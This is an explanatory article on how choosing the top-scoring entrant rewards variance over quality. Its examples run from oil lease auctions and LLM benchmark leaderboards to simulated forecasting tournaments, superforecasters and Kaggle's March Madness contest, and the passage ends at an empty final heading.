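# How picking the top-ranked entrant rewards variance over quality

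## Why the top score is a biased guide to quality

Many decisions are made by scoring a number of candidates and taking the one with the highest score. Universities rank applicants by exam results, and investors rank fund managers by past returns. Companies that want to use a language model (a program that generates text) often start with the one that solves the most tasks on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Forecasting tournaments give the prize to the entrant whose predictions came closest. In each case the score is a measurement with some error in it, and taking the largest of many such measurements has side effects. Economists, statisticians and decision analysts worked these out separately, so the literature has several names for closely related effects: the winner's curse, regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse.

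### Score, quality and noise

One small model covers all of these cases. Call anything that someone scores and ranks an entrant, whether it is a forecaster, a language model or one of several candidate answers to a question. An entrant's quality is its expected score over many repetitions of the test. Noise is the part of an observed score that would change if the organisers ran the test again on fresh items or outcomes. Then

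observed score = quality + noise

For any one entrant the noise averages zero, so a single score is an unbiased estimate of quality. Entrants can still differ in variance, which measures how widely their scores spread around their quality from one test to the next. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, expresses this spread in the same units as the score. Quality here means quality at the test in question, whether or not that test measures anything useful.

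Suppose that k entrants have the same quality and that their scores include independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation. If F(v) is the probability that one score falls below v, the probability that all k scores do is F(v)^k, as Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. This probability shrinks quickly as k grows, so a high top score becomes likely. On average, the top score exceeds the shared quality by 0.56 standard deviations when k is 2, 1.54 when k is 10, 1.87 when k is 20 and 2.51 when k is 100. The growth slows after the first few entrants, and going from 10 to 100 adds slightly less than one standard deviation.

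Suppose twenty language models would each solve 70% of tasks in the long run, and a benchmark tests each of them on 500 pass-or-fail tasks. The standard error of each measured percentage is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 points. If the models' errors are independent, the top model will score about 70 + 1.87 × 2.05 = 73.8%, and by symmetry the bottom one will score about 66.2%. The results would show a gap of more than seven points between equally good models.

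Independence is a doubtful assumption when every model faces the same 500 tasks, because a hard batch lowers all the scores together. Suppose the errors correlate at 0.5. Half of the noise variance is then common to all the models, and it doesn't affect the ranking because it moves every score by the same amount. The other half has a standard deviation of 2.05 × √0.5, or 1.45 points, so the top model scores about 72.7%. Shared tasks therefore remove less than a third of the bias in this example.

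### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The tendency of the top score to exceed the winner's quality is usually called the winner's curse, a name from the oil industry. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971, and Thaler (1988) retells their argument in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for the right to drill a tract of land that is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates of its value are right on average but scatter widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win, so the winner tends to be whoever overestimated most. It may lose money, or it may earn less than it expected. Only the disappointment carries over directly to rankings, where nobody bids for the top place.

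Bids did vary widely. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Thaler notes that such figures do not prove that any bidder was irrational, and the later evidence on profits is mixed. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau reanalyzed the same sales with a lower discount rate and found profits, but 12 of the 18 firms or consortiums that bid most often would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

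A classroom experiment that Thaler also describes isolates the effect more cleanly. Bazerman and Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners overpaid on average even though the students as a group had underestimated the value.

Selection alone can make the top-ranked option disappoint, even without the competition that seems to cause the trouble in the oil case. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a single analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, that option turns out to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased. A year later, other researchers published a paper that overlaps heavily with Smith and Winkler's and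 offers two solutions. It has had three citations in twenty years, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of those researchers.

Ben-Haim gives a short proof. Let A be the entrant with the highest score and B the entrant with the highest quality, who may be the same entrant. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's quality is at most as high as B's, so A's noise (score minus quality) is at least as high as B's. B's identity does not depend on the scores, so B's noise averages zero. A's noise therefore averages zero or more. The proof requires only that each entrant's own score is unbiased. It does not require normal distributions, independence or equal qualities.

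### Scoring the winner again

Held-out rescoring removes the winner's favourable noise by scoring it again on data that played no part in selecting it. This works because the favourable noise is tied to the particular items on which the winner was ahead. The new score is still noisy, but the noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, used this to measure how large the winner's curse is on real benchmarks for language models. They took 14 benchmarks, split the tasks of each at random into halves, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, and repeated the split 200 times. The score of the top-ranked model on the first half exceeded its score on the second by 2.38 percentage points on average. Halving a benchmark makes the ranking noisier, and by their theory the full task sets would show a bias smaller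 by a factor of about √2, which would bring it to roughly 1.7 points. (They also propose a correction by bootstrap, that is, by resampling the observed tasks, for cases where nobody has held any data back.)

The organisers cannot use the tasks they reserve for rescoring to rank entrants. The obvious alternative is to enlarge the test, but this reduces the inflation slowly. The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many. For the twenty identical models above, with independent errors, 2,000 tasks would still leave the leader's score about 1.9 points too high, and getting the inflation under one point would take some 7,300 tasks.

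### Why erratic entrants come first more often

So far every entrant's score has been equally noisy, and the only harm has been that the winner's score overstates its quality. If the scores differ in variance, the ranking can also consistently put the wrong entrant on top.

Suppose one entrant always scores 80, while each of its rivals has scores that average 76, with a standard deviation of 5. A single rival beats the steady entrant 21% of the time, since it needs a score 0.8 standard deviations above its average. With ten such rivals, the chance that at least one beats the steady entrant is 91%. The highest of the ten rivals' scores is about 83.7 on average, but the rival that earned it would average 76 if scored again.

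The steady entrant thus wins about 9.2% of these contests, barely more than the 9.1% it would win if the organisers drew lots among the eleven. The scores contain a good deal of information about who is best, but taking the maximum throws away almost all of it. Rescoring the winner would show that its 83.7 was inflated, but the organisers would have to rescore the rest of the field as well to find the entrant worth 80.

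March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modeled how the number of rivals affects the importance of average performance and variance in a competition to be first. One firm, with its own average and variance, competes against N identical rivals. It has an advantage if its chance of coming first exceeds an equal share, 1/(N + 1). With a single rival, a higher average always gives an advantage, whatever the variance. With more rivals, extra variance can make up for a lower average. The weight of variance grows with N, and in the limit the average becomes irrelevant.

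An entrant wins by beating the best rival score. Suppose a more variable entrant has an average 0.5 standard deviations below an ordinary entrant's, but its scores spread 1.5 times as widely. If the best rival score equals the ordinary entrant's average, the ordinary entrant beats it half the time and the more variable one 37% of the time. If the best rival score is 2.5 standard deviations above that average, which is about where the best of a hundred scores tends to lie, the ordinary entrant beats it 0.6% of the time and the more variable one 2.3%. Their chances are equal when the best rival score is exactly 1 standard deviation above the average. The best of just four ordinary scores averages 1.03 standard deviations above it, so the worse entrant can be the likelier winner even in a small field.

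March points out that variability, which helps an entrant finish first, hurts one trying to avoid finishing last. He also notes that training and standard procedures often raise a firm's average performance while making it more uniform, which can lower the firm's chance of being the best of many.

The ten erratic entrants may have a high variance without seeking it. But an entrant who understands the contest and can choose its variance has a reason to raise it, so the contest changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. March expected weaker competitors to do this first, giving up some average performance for a better chance of an extreme result. Stronger competitors would then have to do the same, and ability and effort would hardly affect who wins. Forecasters can raise their variance just by stating more extreme probabilities than they believe, and Kaggle's yearly contest to predict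 the March Madness basketball tournament tempts entrants to do so.

People often call all of these effects the winner's curse, but each needs a different remedy. If the winner's score is overstated, the organisers need a better estimate of the winner's quality. If erratic entrants crowd out good ones, the organisers need a different way of choosing. If entrants gamble on purpose, the organisers need to change the rules so that gambling no longer helps.

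### Regression to the mean and shrinkage

The fall from 83.7 to 76 is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of entrants with extreme scores on one occasion to score closer to the average on the next. Gary Smith explains it with a test on which the average score is 50 and one person gets 90. This person could have an ability above 90 and have been unlucky, or an ability below 90 and have been lucky. Far more people have abilities below 90 than above it, so this person was probably lucky and can be expected to score lower next time.

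Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, compared the batting averages of 18 major-league players over their first 45 at bats of the 1970 season with their averages over the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente, whom they included because he had started so well, fell from .400 to .346. The next three players fell from .378 to .298, from .356 to .276 and from .333 to .222, according to the copy of the data in huynhnguyen (2016), *Baseball Batting Average Shrinkage Estimates*. A batter whose true average is .270 has a standard error of about .066 over 45 at bats, so a gap of .100 between two players early in the season is weak evidence that one is the better hitter.

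If extreme scores are predictably too extreme, one can correct them in advance by pulling each score toward the average of the group. The correction is called shrinkage. In its simplest form, where both qualities and noise are normally distributed,

estimated quality = group average + w × (score − group average)

with

w = variance of quality across entrants / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

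If qualities vary as much as the noise does, w is one half, and an entrant that scores ten points above the group average is estimated to be five points above it. If all the entrants are identical, as in the example of the twenty models, w is zero and the leader's 73.8% shrinks to the group average of about 70%. In practice nobody knows how much the qualities vary, but the scores contain evidence of it. The James–Stein estimator, which Efron and Morris applied, does the estimation and the shrinking in one step. The Stanford course notes *Regression to the mean* present a version that multiplies each of n scores by 1 − (n − 2)σ²/‖Z‖², where σ² is the noise variance and ‖Z‖² is the sum of the squared scores, each measured from the point it shrinks toward. If the scores are pure noise, that sum averages nσ² and the multiplier comes out near zero. If they spread much more widely than noise could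 explain, the multiplier is close to one and the scores barely shrink.

With equal noise for everyone, shrinkage moves all the scores toward the average by the same proportion, so it corrects the winner's score without changing the order. Shrinkage can change the decision when noise is unequal, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also points out, because a very noisy option at the top can drop behind a lower-scoring one that was measured accurately. Suppose past contests suggest that quality among the steady entrant and its ten rivals is centred on 77 with a standard deviation of 3. For an erratic entrant, w is 9/(9 + 25), or 0.26, so a score of 83.7 shrinks to about 78.8. The steady entrant has no noise, so its w is 1, and it keeps its 80 and takes first place.

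Smith and Winkler recommend the same procedure in Bayesian terms. The analyst writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, combines it with the estimates and ranks the options by the resulting averages. They prove that this removes the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim objects by asking where the probability distributions come from. A prior that is too narrow would pull the estimate for a truly outstanding entrant too close to the average. Shrinkage also requires knowing how noisy each entrant's results are, which a single score per entrant does not show. In the example above, someone who saw only one round of results could not tell the steady 80 from a lucky one.

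### When ranking does find the best

Picking the top score works well if the noise is equal across entrants and small compared with the gaps in their quality. Smith and Winkler (2006) quantified the second condition by simulating three options with equally spaced true values and independent noise of the same size on each. An error in the simulation affected their figures for how much the top score overstates true value, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures that are considerably larger. For a gap of one standard deviation, the corrected overstatement is 0.54, up from 0.22. The table gives the corrected results and converts each gap into points on the 500-task benchmark used earlier.

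| Gap between neighbours, in standard deviations of noise | Approximate gap on a 500-task benchmark | Chance that the truly best option ranks first | Average overstatement of the top score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 2 points | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 4 points | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 6 points | 98% | 0.07 |

The overstatement is largest in the first row, but the choice there does no harm because the three options are equally good. Wrong picks do the most harm at intermediate gaps, which are wide enough to matter but narrow enough for noise to hide. Positive correlation between the errors also makes the best option easier to identify. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the part of the noise that can change the order shrinks to 1.45 points, and a gap of about 4.3 points, rather than 6, gives a 98% chance of picking the best option. *Quantifying Ranking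 Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) stresses the advantages of confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values) for a model's rank over intervals for its score. An interval for the rank shows directly whether noise could move the leader out of first place.

The condition of equal noise is easier to overlook. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on this problem. If the reliability of the assessments varies enough between options, the highest estimate predictably belongs to the wrong one. An extreme score is then evidence that the entrant is erratic.

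The shape of the noise also matters, as does whether it is redrawn. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each equally likely to have high or low skill, whose performance was skill plus luck. Every period, they replaced the worst-performing tenth with new firms. When each firm drew its luck once, on entry, from a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When the luck came from a long-tailed distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values, the share rose at first and then fell back toward its initial 50%, because the firms that survived a hundred rounds needed luck so large that skill made no difference. Repeating the selection did not help, since each firm kept the same luck from round to round. When firms drew new luck every period, the share of skilled firms rose throughout with both distributions.

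## A simulated forecasting tournament of 300 contestants

Forecasting tournaments are a good test of these ideas because every contestant answers the same questions and the scoring rewards accuracy. Contestants state a probability for each of a list of future events. Organisers usually score them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Yet in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019, journal version 2021), Aldous simulated a tournament in which the most accurate contestants never win.

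### Splitting the score into chance and error

Suppose an event has true probability p and a contestant states q. The score is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

where the last step adds and subtracts p². The first term depends only on the event. Someone who knew every true probability would still pay it, and Aldous suggests calling it "irreducible randomness". The second term is the contestant's squared error. Over n questions the terms add up to

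expected total score = Σ p(1 − p) + nσ²

where σ² is the contestant's mean squared error, the average of (q − p)². Its square root σ measures how far the stated probabilities typically lie from the true ones. The first term is the same for everybody, so contestants' expected scores differ only through σ. Over enough questions, ranking by score would rank contestants by accuracy.

### The simulation

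Aldous's tournament has 100 questions, ten at each of the true probabilities 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. On a question with true probability p, a contestant with error σ states p + σ or p − σ with equal probability, cut off at 0 and 1. The direction of the error is independent across questions and contestants. The 300 contestants have errors spaced evenly from 0 to 0.3. A contestant who always states the true probability has an expected score of 16.75, and an error of 0.1 adds a little under one point.

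The better forecaster usually wins a comparison between two contestants. The table gives the chance of this in Aldous's simulations.

| Error of the more accurate contestant | Rival's error 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 87% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | | 77% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.10 | | | 78% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.15 | | | | 76% | 92% | 97% |
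| 0.20 | | | | | 76% | 91% |
| 0.25 | | | | | | 73% |

With 300 contestants, the winner is most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the few best forecasters never win. The first row of the table suggests this result. Each rival has a modest chance of beating the perfect forecaster, but across the field those chances add up to about 34 rivals with a better score in an average tournament.

The result does not depend on contestants missing by exactly σ. The effect was stronger when Aldous drew each stated probability at random from a range around the true one. In one field of less accurate contestants, the top ten finishers showed much the same pattern as the winners.

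### Why the most accurate contestants lose

The mechanism is easiest to see in another of Aldous's tournaments, in which all 100 true probabilities are 0.5. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 every time, scores 0.25 on each question whatever happens, and finishes with 25. A contestant who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random scores 0.16 on a question when the guess is on the right side of 0.5 and 0.36 when it is on the wrong side. This contestant's total averages 26, with a standard deviation of 1. To beat the perfect forecaster by scoring below 25, the contestant must be on the right side at least 56 times, which happens about 14% of the time.

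A contestant who forecasts 0.3 or 0.7 has an average score of 29, with a standard deviation of 2, and beats the perfect forecaster only about 2% of the time. But if 100 such contestants enter, there is about an 83% chance that at least one will beat the perfect forecaster.

The cost of an error grows with its square, while the luck it brings grows only in proportion to it. In the main simulation, a contestant with error σ scores on average about 100σ² worse than the perfect forecaster, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 8.2σ. Doubling the error from 0.05 to 0.1 therefore quadruples the cost, from 0.25 points to 1, but only doubles the spread, from 0.41 points to 0.82. For small errors the spread is the larger of the two. A contestant whose luck is z standard deviations better than average beats the perfect forecaster by

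8.2σz − 100σ²

which is largest when σ is about 0.041z. Coming first among 300 takes luck of roughly 2.5 standard deviations, and that puts the best error for winning at about 0.10. The contestant with that error is the 100th most accurate, where Aldous's simulated winners cluster.

This also explains why the effect weakens in a less accurate field. Aldous moved the range of errors up from 0–0.3 to 0.05–0.35, then to 0.1–0.4 and 0.15–0.45. An error of 0.10 belongs to roughly the 50th most accurate contestant when the range is 0.05–0.35 and to the most accurate when it is 0.1–0.4, while in the last range everyone's error is larger. As the range moves up, the chance of winning soon starts to fall with rank, though the winners are still less concentrated among the very best than intuition suggests. Winning is therefore strong evidence of superior ability only when even the better forecasters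 are some way from the true probabilities.

Asking more questions helps, but slowly. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers a forecaster who is off by 0.1 on events with a true probability of 0.5. This forecaster beats a perfect one about 16% of the time over 100 questions and about 2% of the time over 400. In a field of 300, though, asking 400 questions would only halve the error that gives the best chance of winning, to about 0.05, and the most likely winner would still rank around 50th in accuracy.

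Forecasting 60% or 40% when the true probability is 50% is almost as likely to help a contestant as to hurt, whereas in sport, Aldous notes, a mistake usually hurts and rarely turns out to be lucky. An accurate forecaster can therefore gain by adding some error on purpose. In den Rooijen's simulations of the same tournament (*Competing in a Prediction Tournament*, 2026), the most accurate contestants won more often when they exaggerated their forecasts towards 0 or 1, unless all their opponents did so too.

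### If forecasters make the same mistakes

The most doubtful assumption in the simulation, as Aldous acknowledges, is that contestants' errors are independent. The 300 simulated contestants scatter evenly around the true probabilities, so some are bound to land on the lucky side of many questions. Real forecasters read much the same news, and when it is misleading, most of them will err in the same direction and make fewer distinct guesses.

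The formula above shows how much this matters. In the extreme case, all contestants err in the same direction on every question and differ only in the size of their errors, so they are lucky or unlucky together. About half the time, the errors hurt their scores on balance and the most accurate contestant wins. Otherwise, someone with moderately large errors wins; with good luck of one standard deviation, the winner's error is about 0.04. In an intermediate case, where half the variance of each contestant's errors is shared, the typical winner's error is about 0.07, so the most likely winner ranks around 70th in accuracy.

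Aldous simulated two kinds of systematic bias. If all contestants overestimate probabilities, the most accurate one has a comparatively large chance of winning, because overestimates score badly whenever fewer events happen than expected. If half the field overestimates and the other half underestimates, near-perfect forecasters tend to win when the outcomes are balanced, and lucky biased ones win some of the other tournaments. With shared errors, the best forecasters have a real chance of winning but are far from certain to win.

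### What happened to the superforecasters

The main evidence that good tournament results reflect skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments on world politics sponsored by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. About 2,200 volunteers took part in the first year, which had 85 scored questions. The researchers then took the top five forecasters from each of 12 experimental conditions, about 2% of the total, and put these 60 "superforecasters" into five elite teams for the second year, which had 114 questions.

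The superforecasters did not fall back towards the average, although they should have if their first-year results had been mostly luck. Some experts had predicted that they would, in an informal survey by Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), described in *Forecasting Tournaments*. The project used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2, and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. For forecasts made in a question's first week, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the second year, against 0.40 for ordinary teams with training in probability and 0.46 for untrained individuals. For forecasts made in the last week, the scores were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26. Superforecasters chosen in this way stayed accurate "year after year", according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

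Nobody knows the true probabilities of such events, so researchers cannot measure σ directly. They can split the average Brier score in another way that needs only the record of forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = variability − resolution + calibration

Variability depends on how often the events happened overall, and no forecaster can change it. The other two terms come from grouping forecasts of the same probability. Calibration is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its events that happened, so zero is perfect. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, and it is high for forecasters who separate likely events from unlikely ones.

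If half of all events happen, someone who always says 0.5 has perfect calibration, no resolution and a score of 0.25 (on the scale from 0 to 1). Someone who says 0.8 for events that happen 80% of the time and 0.2 for events that happen 20% of the time has a resolution of 0.09 and a score of 0.16. Mellers and colleagues found that the superforecasters had better calibration and resolution than trained members of ordinary teams, and that much of their accuracy came from resolution.

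However, the comparison between the two years does not separate skill from treatment, because in the second year the superforecasters had one another as teammates and made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 for ordinary teams. Those advantages could have hidden some regression to the mean. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that there was some regression. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between years across all forecasters was 0.65. He takes the 70% as proof that their success was mostly not luck.

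The two figures are hard to reconcile if only selection mattered. If scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that only about 27% of the top 2% were still there a year later. The elite teams and the extra effort probably account for part of the difference. The project's 2015 paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Tetlock and colleagues left open how well the superforecasters would have done without the label.

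Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, ran a cleaner test on 743 forecasters who took part in both years and never joined the elite teams. They picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst after only 25 questions had closed, then compared the two groups on the remaining 174. The gap averaged 0.54 standard deviations and lasted the full two years. They estimated reliability at 0.88 using Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the same people do well across questions. Some of this consistency came from training and teamwork, which also improved accuracy and which many people kept throughout, but luck on separate questions could not produce it.

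Later analyses found less stability from season to season. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews studies of the same project in which the correlation between forecasters' leaderboard ranks was 0.37 from the second season to the third and 0.44 from the third to the fourth. In prediction markets, where traders were ranked by earnings, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. With a correlation of 0.4, a forecaster two standard deviations above average in one season can expect to be 0.8 standard deviations above average in the next.

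Forecasters' accuracy on one random half of their questions correlated at 0.75 with their accuracy on the other half, perhaps because both halves reflect the same periods of effort. In a later IARPA competition, similar correlations between two sets of questions were 0.36 for volunteers and 0.54 for paid online workers.

Selecting on past results can still help with correlations of this size. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd prediction systems*, found that small groups of elite forecasters outperformed larger, less selective crowds. Their data covered 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions over four years, according to Overcoming Bias' *Elite-Only Financial Markets*. But in another tournament, CSET Foretell, a rival team's relative Brier score was four times better than the "top forecaster" team's, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, which a member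 of the rival team co-wrote.

This is consistent with Aldous, because picking a good group is easier than picking the best individual. His typical winner, about 100th of 300, is still more accurate than two thirds of the field. In a second tournament, that contestant's expected score would be about 17.7, against 19.3 for the average contestant. The winner would lose roughly half the lead from the first tournament but would still look skilled. Researchers who followed such winners would see them stay accurate, and could easily conclude that they had found the best forecasters.

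MacKay won a tournament that his mathematics department at the University of York ran on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. His average score was 0.298 (lower is better), whereas giving equal probabilities to a win, a draw and a loss in every match would have scored 0.333. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if the margin exceeds 0.02. He won by 0.002 and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

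## Kaggle's March Madness contest

The data-science website Kaggle has run a forecasting contest with cash prizes almost every March since 2014. Entrants forecast March Madness, the knockout tournament that decides the US college basketball title. Sixty-eight men's teams qualify, so 68 × 67 / 2 = 2,278 pairs of teams could meet, and in 2014 entrants had to give a win probability for each pair before play began. Only the 63 games played after a preliminary round had cut the field to 64 teams counted towards the score. In most Kaggle contests the organisers already have the answers, but here nobody knows them when entries close.

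Ordinary bracket pools give points for picking winners, and the final is often worth 32 times as much as a first-round game. Kaggle weighted all games equally, and an upset did not wreck the rest of an entry, as Scientific American's *The Best Bracket Big Data Can Build* explained when the sponsor, Intel, put up $15,000 for the first contest. The score was

log loss = −(1/63) × Σ ln(probability given to the team that won)

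Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but its penalties have no upper limit. Lower scores are better, and an entrant who says 50% for every game scores 0.693. In 2018 Virginia, a top seed, lost in the first round to UMBC, one of the lowest seeds. An entry that had given Virginia a 95% chance took a penalty of 3.0 on that game, and one that had given it 99% took a penalty of 4.6. Averaged over 63 games, the difference is 0.026. In 2014 the gap between first place and a score good enough for fourth was less than half that.

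### How lucky the first winners were

The statisticians Michael Lopez and Greg Matthews won in 2014. They built one model from Las Vegas point spreads, the winning margins that bookmakers predict, and another from ratings of how efficiently teams score and defend. Each team could enter twice, and only its better entry counted, so they submitted two blends, one weighted 75:25 towards the spreads and the other the reverse. The forecasts correlated at 0.94. The ratings-heavy blend won with a score of 0.52951, and the other scored 0.54107, which would have placed fourth.

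To find out how much of this was luck, they obtained all 433 entries from Kaggle, simulated the tournament 10,000 times and ranked the entries each time. The simulation needs the true probability of every game, which nobody knows, so they tried five sets of assumed probabilities. The table gives their two entries' chances under each set.

| Assumed true probabilities | Spread-heavy entry comes first | Spread-heavy entry in top 10 | Ratings-heavy entry comes first | Ratings-heavy entry in top 10 |
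|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spread-heavy entry | 15.6% | 48.8% | 2.2% | 20.7% |
| The ratings-heavy entry | 3.9% | 17.7% | 11.7% | 44.5% |
| Median of the top ten entries | 2.0% | 8.9% | 1.9% | 12.0% |
| Median of all entries | 0.9% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 50% for every game | 0% | 0% | 0% | under 0.01% |

An entry with the exact probabilities comes first 12% to 16% of the time, which is 50 to 67 times its 1-in-433 chance in a lottery. It still finishes outside the top ten more than half the time. If the true probabilities are closer to the consensus of the best entries, its chance of winning falls to about 2%. In each of the first four rows, more than three quarters of the 433 entries won at least one of the simulated tournaments.

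An entrant with exact probabilities does better here than in Aldous's simulation, probably because few rivals are close to the real entry treated as the truth, whereas Aldous had dozens of contestants with tiny errors. The first two rows are therefore the most favourable case for Lopez and Matthews, as they acknowledge.

They were also lucky in ways that no simulation covers. Lopez is fairly sure that they mistyped Ohio State as Ohio, which gave a good team a mediocre rating and helped them when Ohio State lost to Dayton in the first round. They moved up to first only because Kaggle disqualified an entrant ahead of them.

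### Declaring an upset certain

The disqualified entrant had submitted the same forecasts under several names, changing the pick for one possible upset in each copy. One copy predicted that Mercer would beat Duke. Mercer won, which added about 3 points to a typical entry's total log loss and none to that copy's. Averaged over 63 games, this improved the copy's score over a typical entry's by about 0.048, four times the gap between first and fourth place.

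Kaggle's rules prohibited the extra names, but anyone could make the bet. Lopez estimated, under a few assumptions, that forecasting a single first-round upset with certainty would have raised his and Matthews's chance of winning in 2014 from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. Such an entry has the worst possible expected score, because its loss is infinite if the favourite wins, so it can win the contest only if the upset happens. If the upset has a 20% chance, the entry must win about a third of the tournaments in which it happens to reach 1 in 15 overall. That is plausible, since the correct call lowers the loss on that game by ln 5 = 1.61 compared with a 20% forecast, and lowers the average loss by 0.026.

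Lopez and Matthews chose not to bet on upsets, but they did use a safer gamble that the two-entry rule made possible. Teams from different halves of the bracket can meet only in the final, so an entrant can submit the same model twice, giving probability 1 to the left half's team in every such pairing on one entry and to the right half's team on the other. One entry is certain to be right about the final, and only the better entry counts. If the final is an even match, that entry saves ln 2 = 0.693 on the game, which lowers its average over 63 games by 0.693/63 = 0.011. That is almost the whole 0.0116 gap between first place (0.52951) and fourth (0.54107).

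In Lopez's simulations of the 2014 tournament, the strategy roughly doubled their chance of winning. But it uses up the second entry, which could otherwise be used for a different model, and Lopez admitted that it seemed disingenuous.

Such bets were common. An entrant who finished 79th of 341 in 2015 reported that most of the top and bottom entrants had adjusted a few games by hand. Lopez saw the pressure to bet on upsets growing, because each additional entrant who does so makes it harder for the others to win. March had predicted the same pattern for competing firms.

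### Modelling the rivals

In 2017 Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, beat more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. He aimed to find "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", as quoted in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), a paper on contest rules that reward honest forecasting.

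He first modelled the probability of each game's outcome. Because Kaggle had released past entries, he could then model what his competitors were likely to submit. Finally, he simulated 10,000 tournaments, each with a full leaderboard of simulated rivals, and looked for the pair of entries that most often put him in the top five, the places that won money that year. A general-purpose optimiser was slow and gave poor results, so he drew many pairs of forecasts at random from the range that was plausible under his game model and kept the best pair.

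He estimated that entering his model's average forecasts would have given him a 15% chance of a top-five place, and that the optimised pair raised it to 25%. Some of that ten-point gain may come simply from having a second entry. Both figures depend on his models, and more entrants in the real 2017 contest achieved low scores than he had predicted. His win is consistent with either figure. A year later, after Kaggle cut the paid places from five to three and offered $50,000, he put his chance of a top-three place at about 4%.

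Landgraf's approach works because even an accurate entry has little chance of winning a prize if it is close to everyone else's. *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition* (2016) tests this by simulating 900 entrants who all know the true odds. Entrant 1 submits those odds, and each later entrant adds slightly more random noise, up to a standard deviation of 0.36. Over 700 tournaments, entrants with more noise always had a worse average place. But the 88 entrants with the least noise, a standard deviation below about 0.035, never won any of the five prizes.

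A second version replaced the noise with exaggeration. Each entrant moved every forecast towards 0 or 1, some slightly and some almost all the way. The five entrants who exaggerated least took about 51% of the prize money. Judging by their winnings, they won all five prizes in about half the tournaments, when too many favourites lost for exaggeration to help, and the remaining money was spread among the other 895 entrants. This resembles the case of fully shared errors in Aldous's tournament, whereas random noise gives each entrant a unique set of forecasts.

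### Third place, then the bottom

Lopez followed one team, BAYZ, that kept betting on upsets. It came third in 2016, finished in the bottom 15 in 2017 and was heading there again when he wrote during the 2018 tournament. Regression to the mean would explain a fall to the middle of the leaderboard, but not two falls to the very bottom. Log loss heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a team that bets confidently on an upset drops to the bottom when the bet fails. Lopez thought BAYZ had not become any worse at forecasting.

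A team's rank can also change a lot from year to year without such bets. Jim Pleuss and Dusty Turner, who compete as "Beat Navy", came 2nd of 707 in 2021 with a model that averages many decision trees. In 2022, with only minor changes to its inputs, they came 430th of 930, and in 2023, with the model unchanged, 737th of 1,033. In *Model Deep Dive*, Pleuss and Turner (2026) describe the 2022 tournament as chaotic, with many upsets. They came 26th of 821 in 2024 after adding information on playing styles. A single year's rank can therefore be a misleading measure of a model's quality.

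### What Kaggle changed

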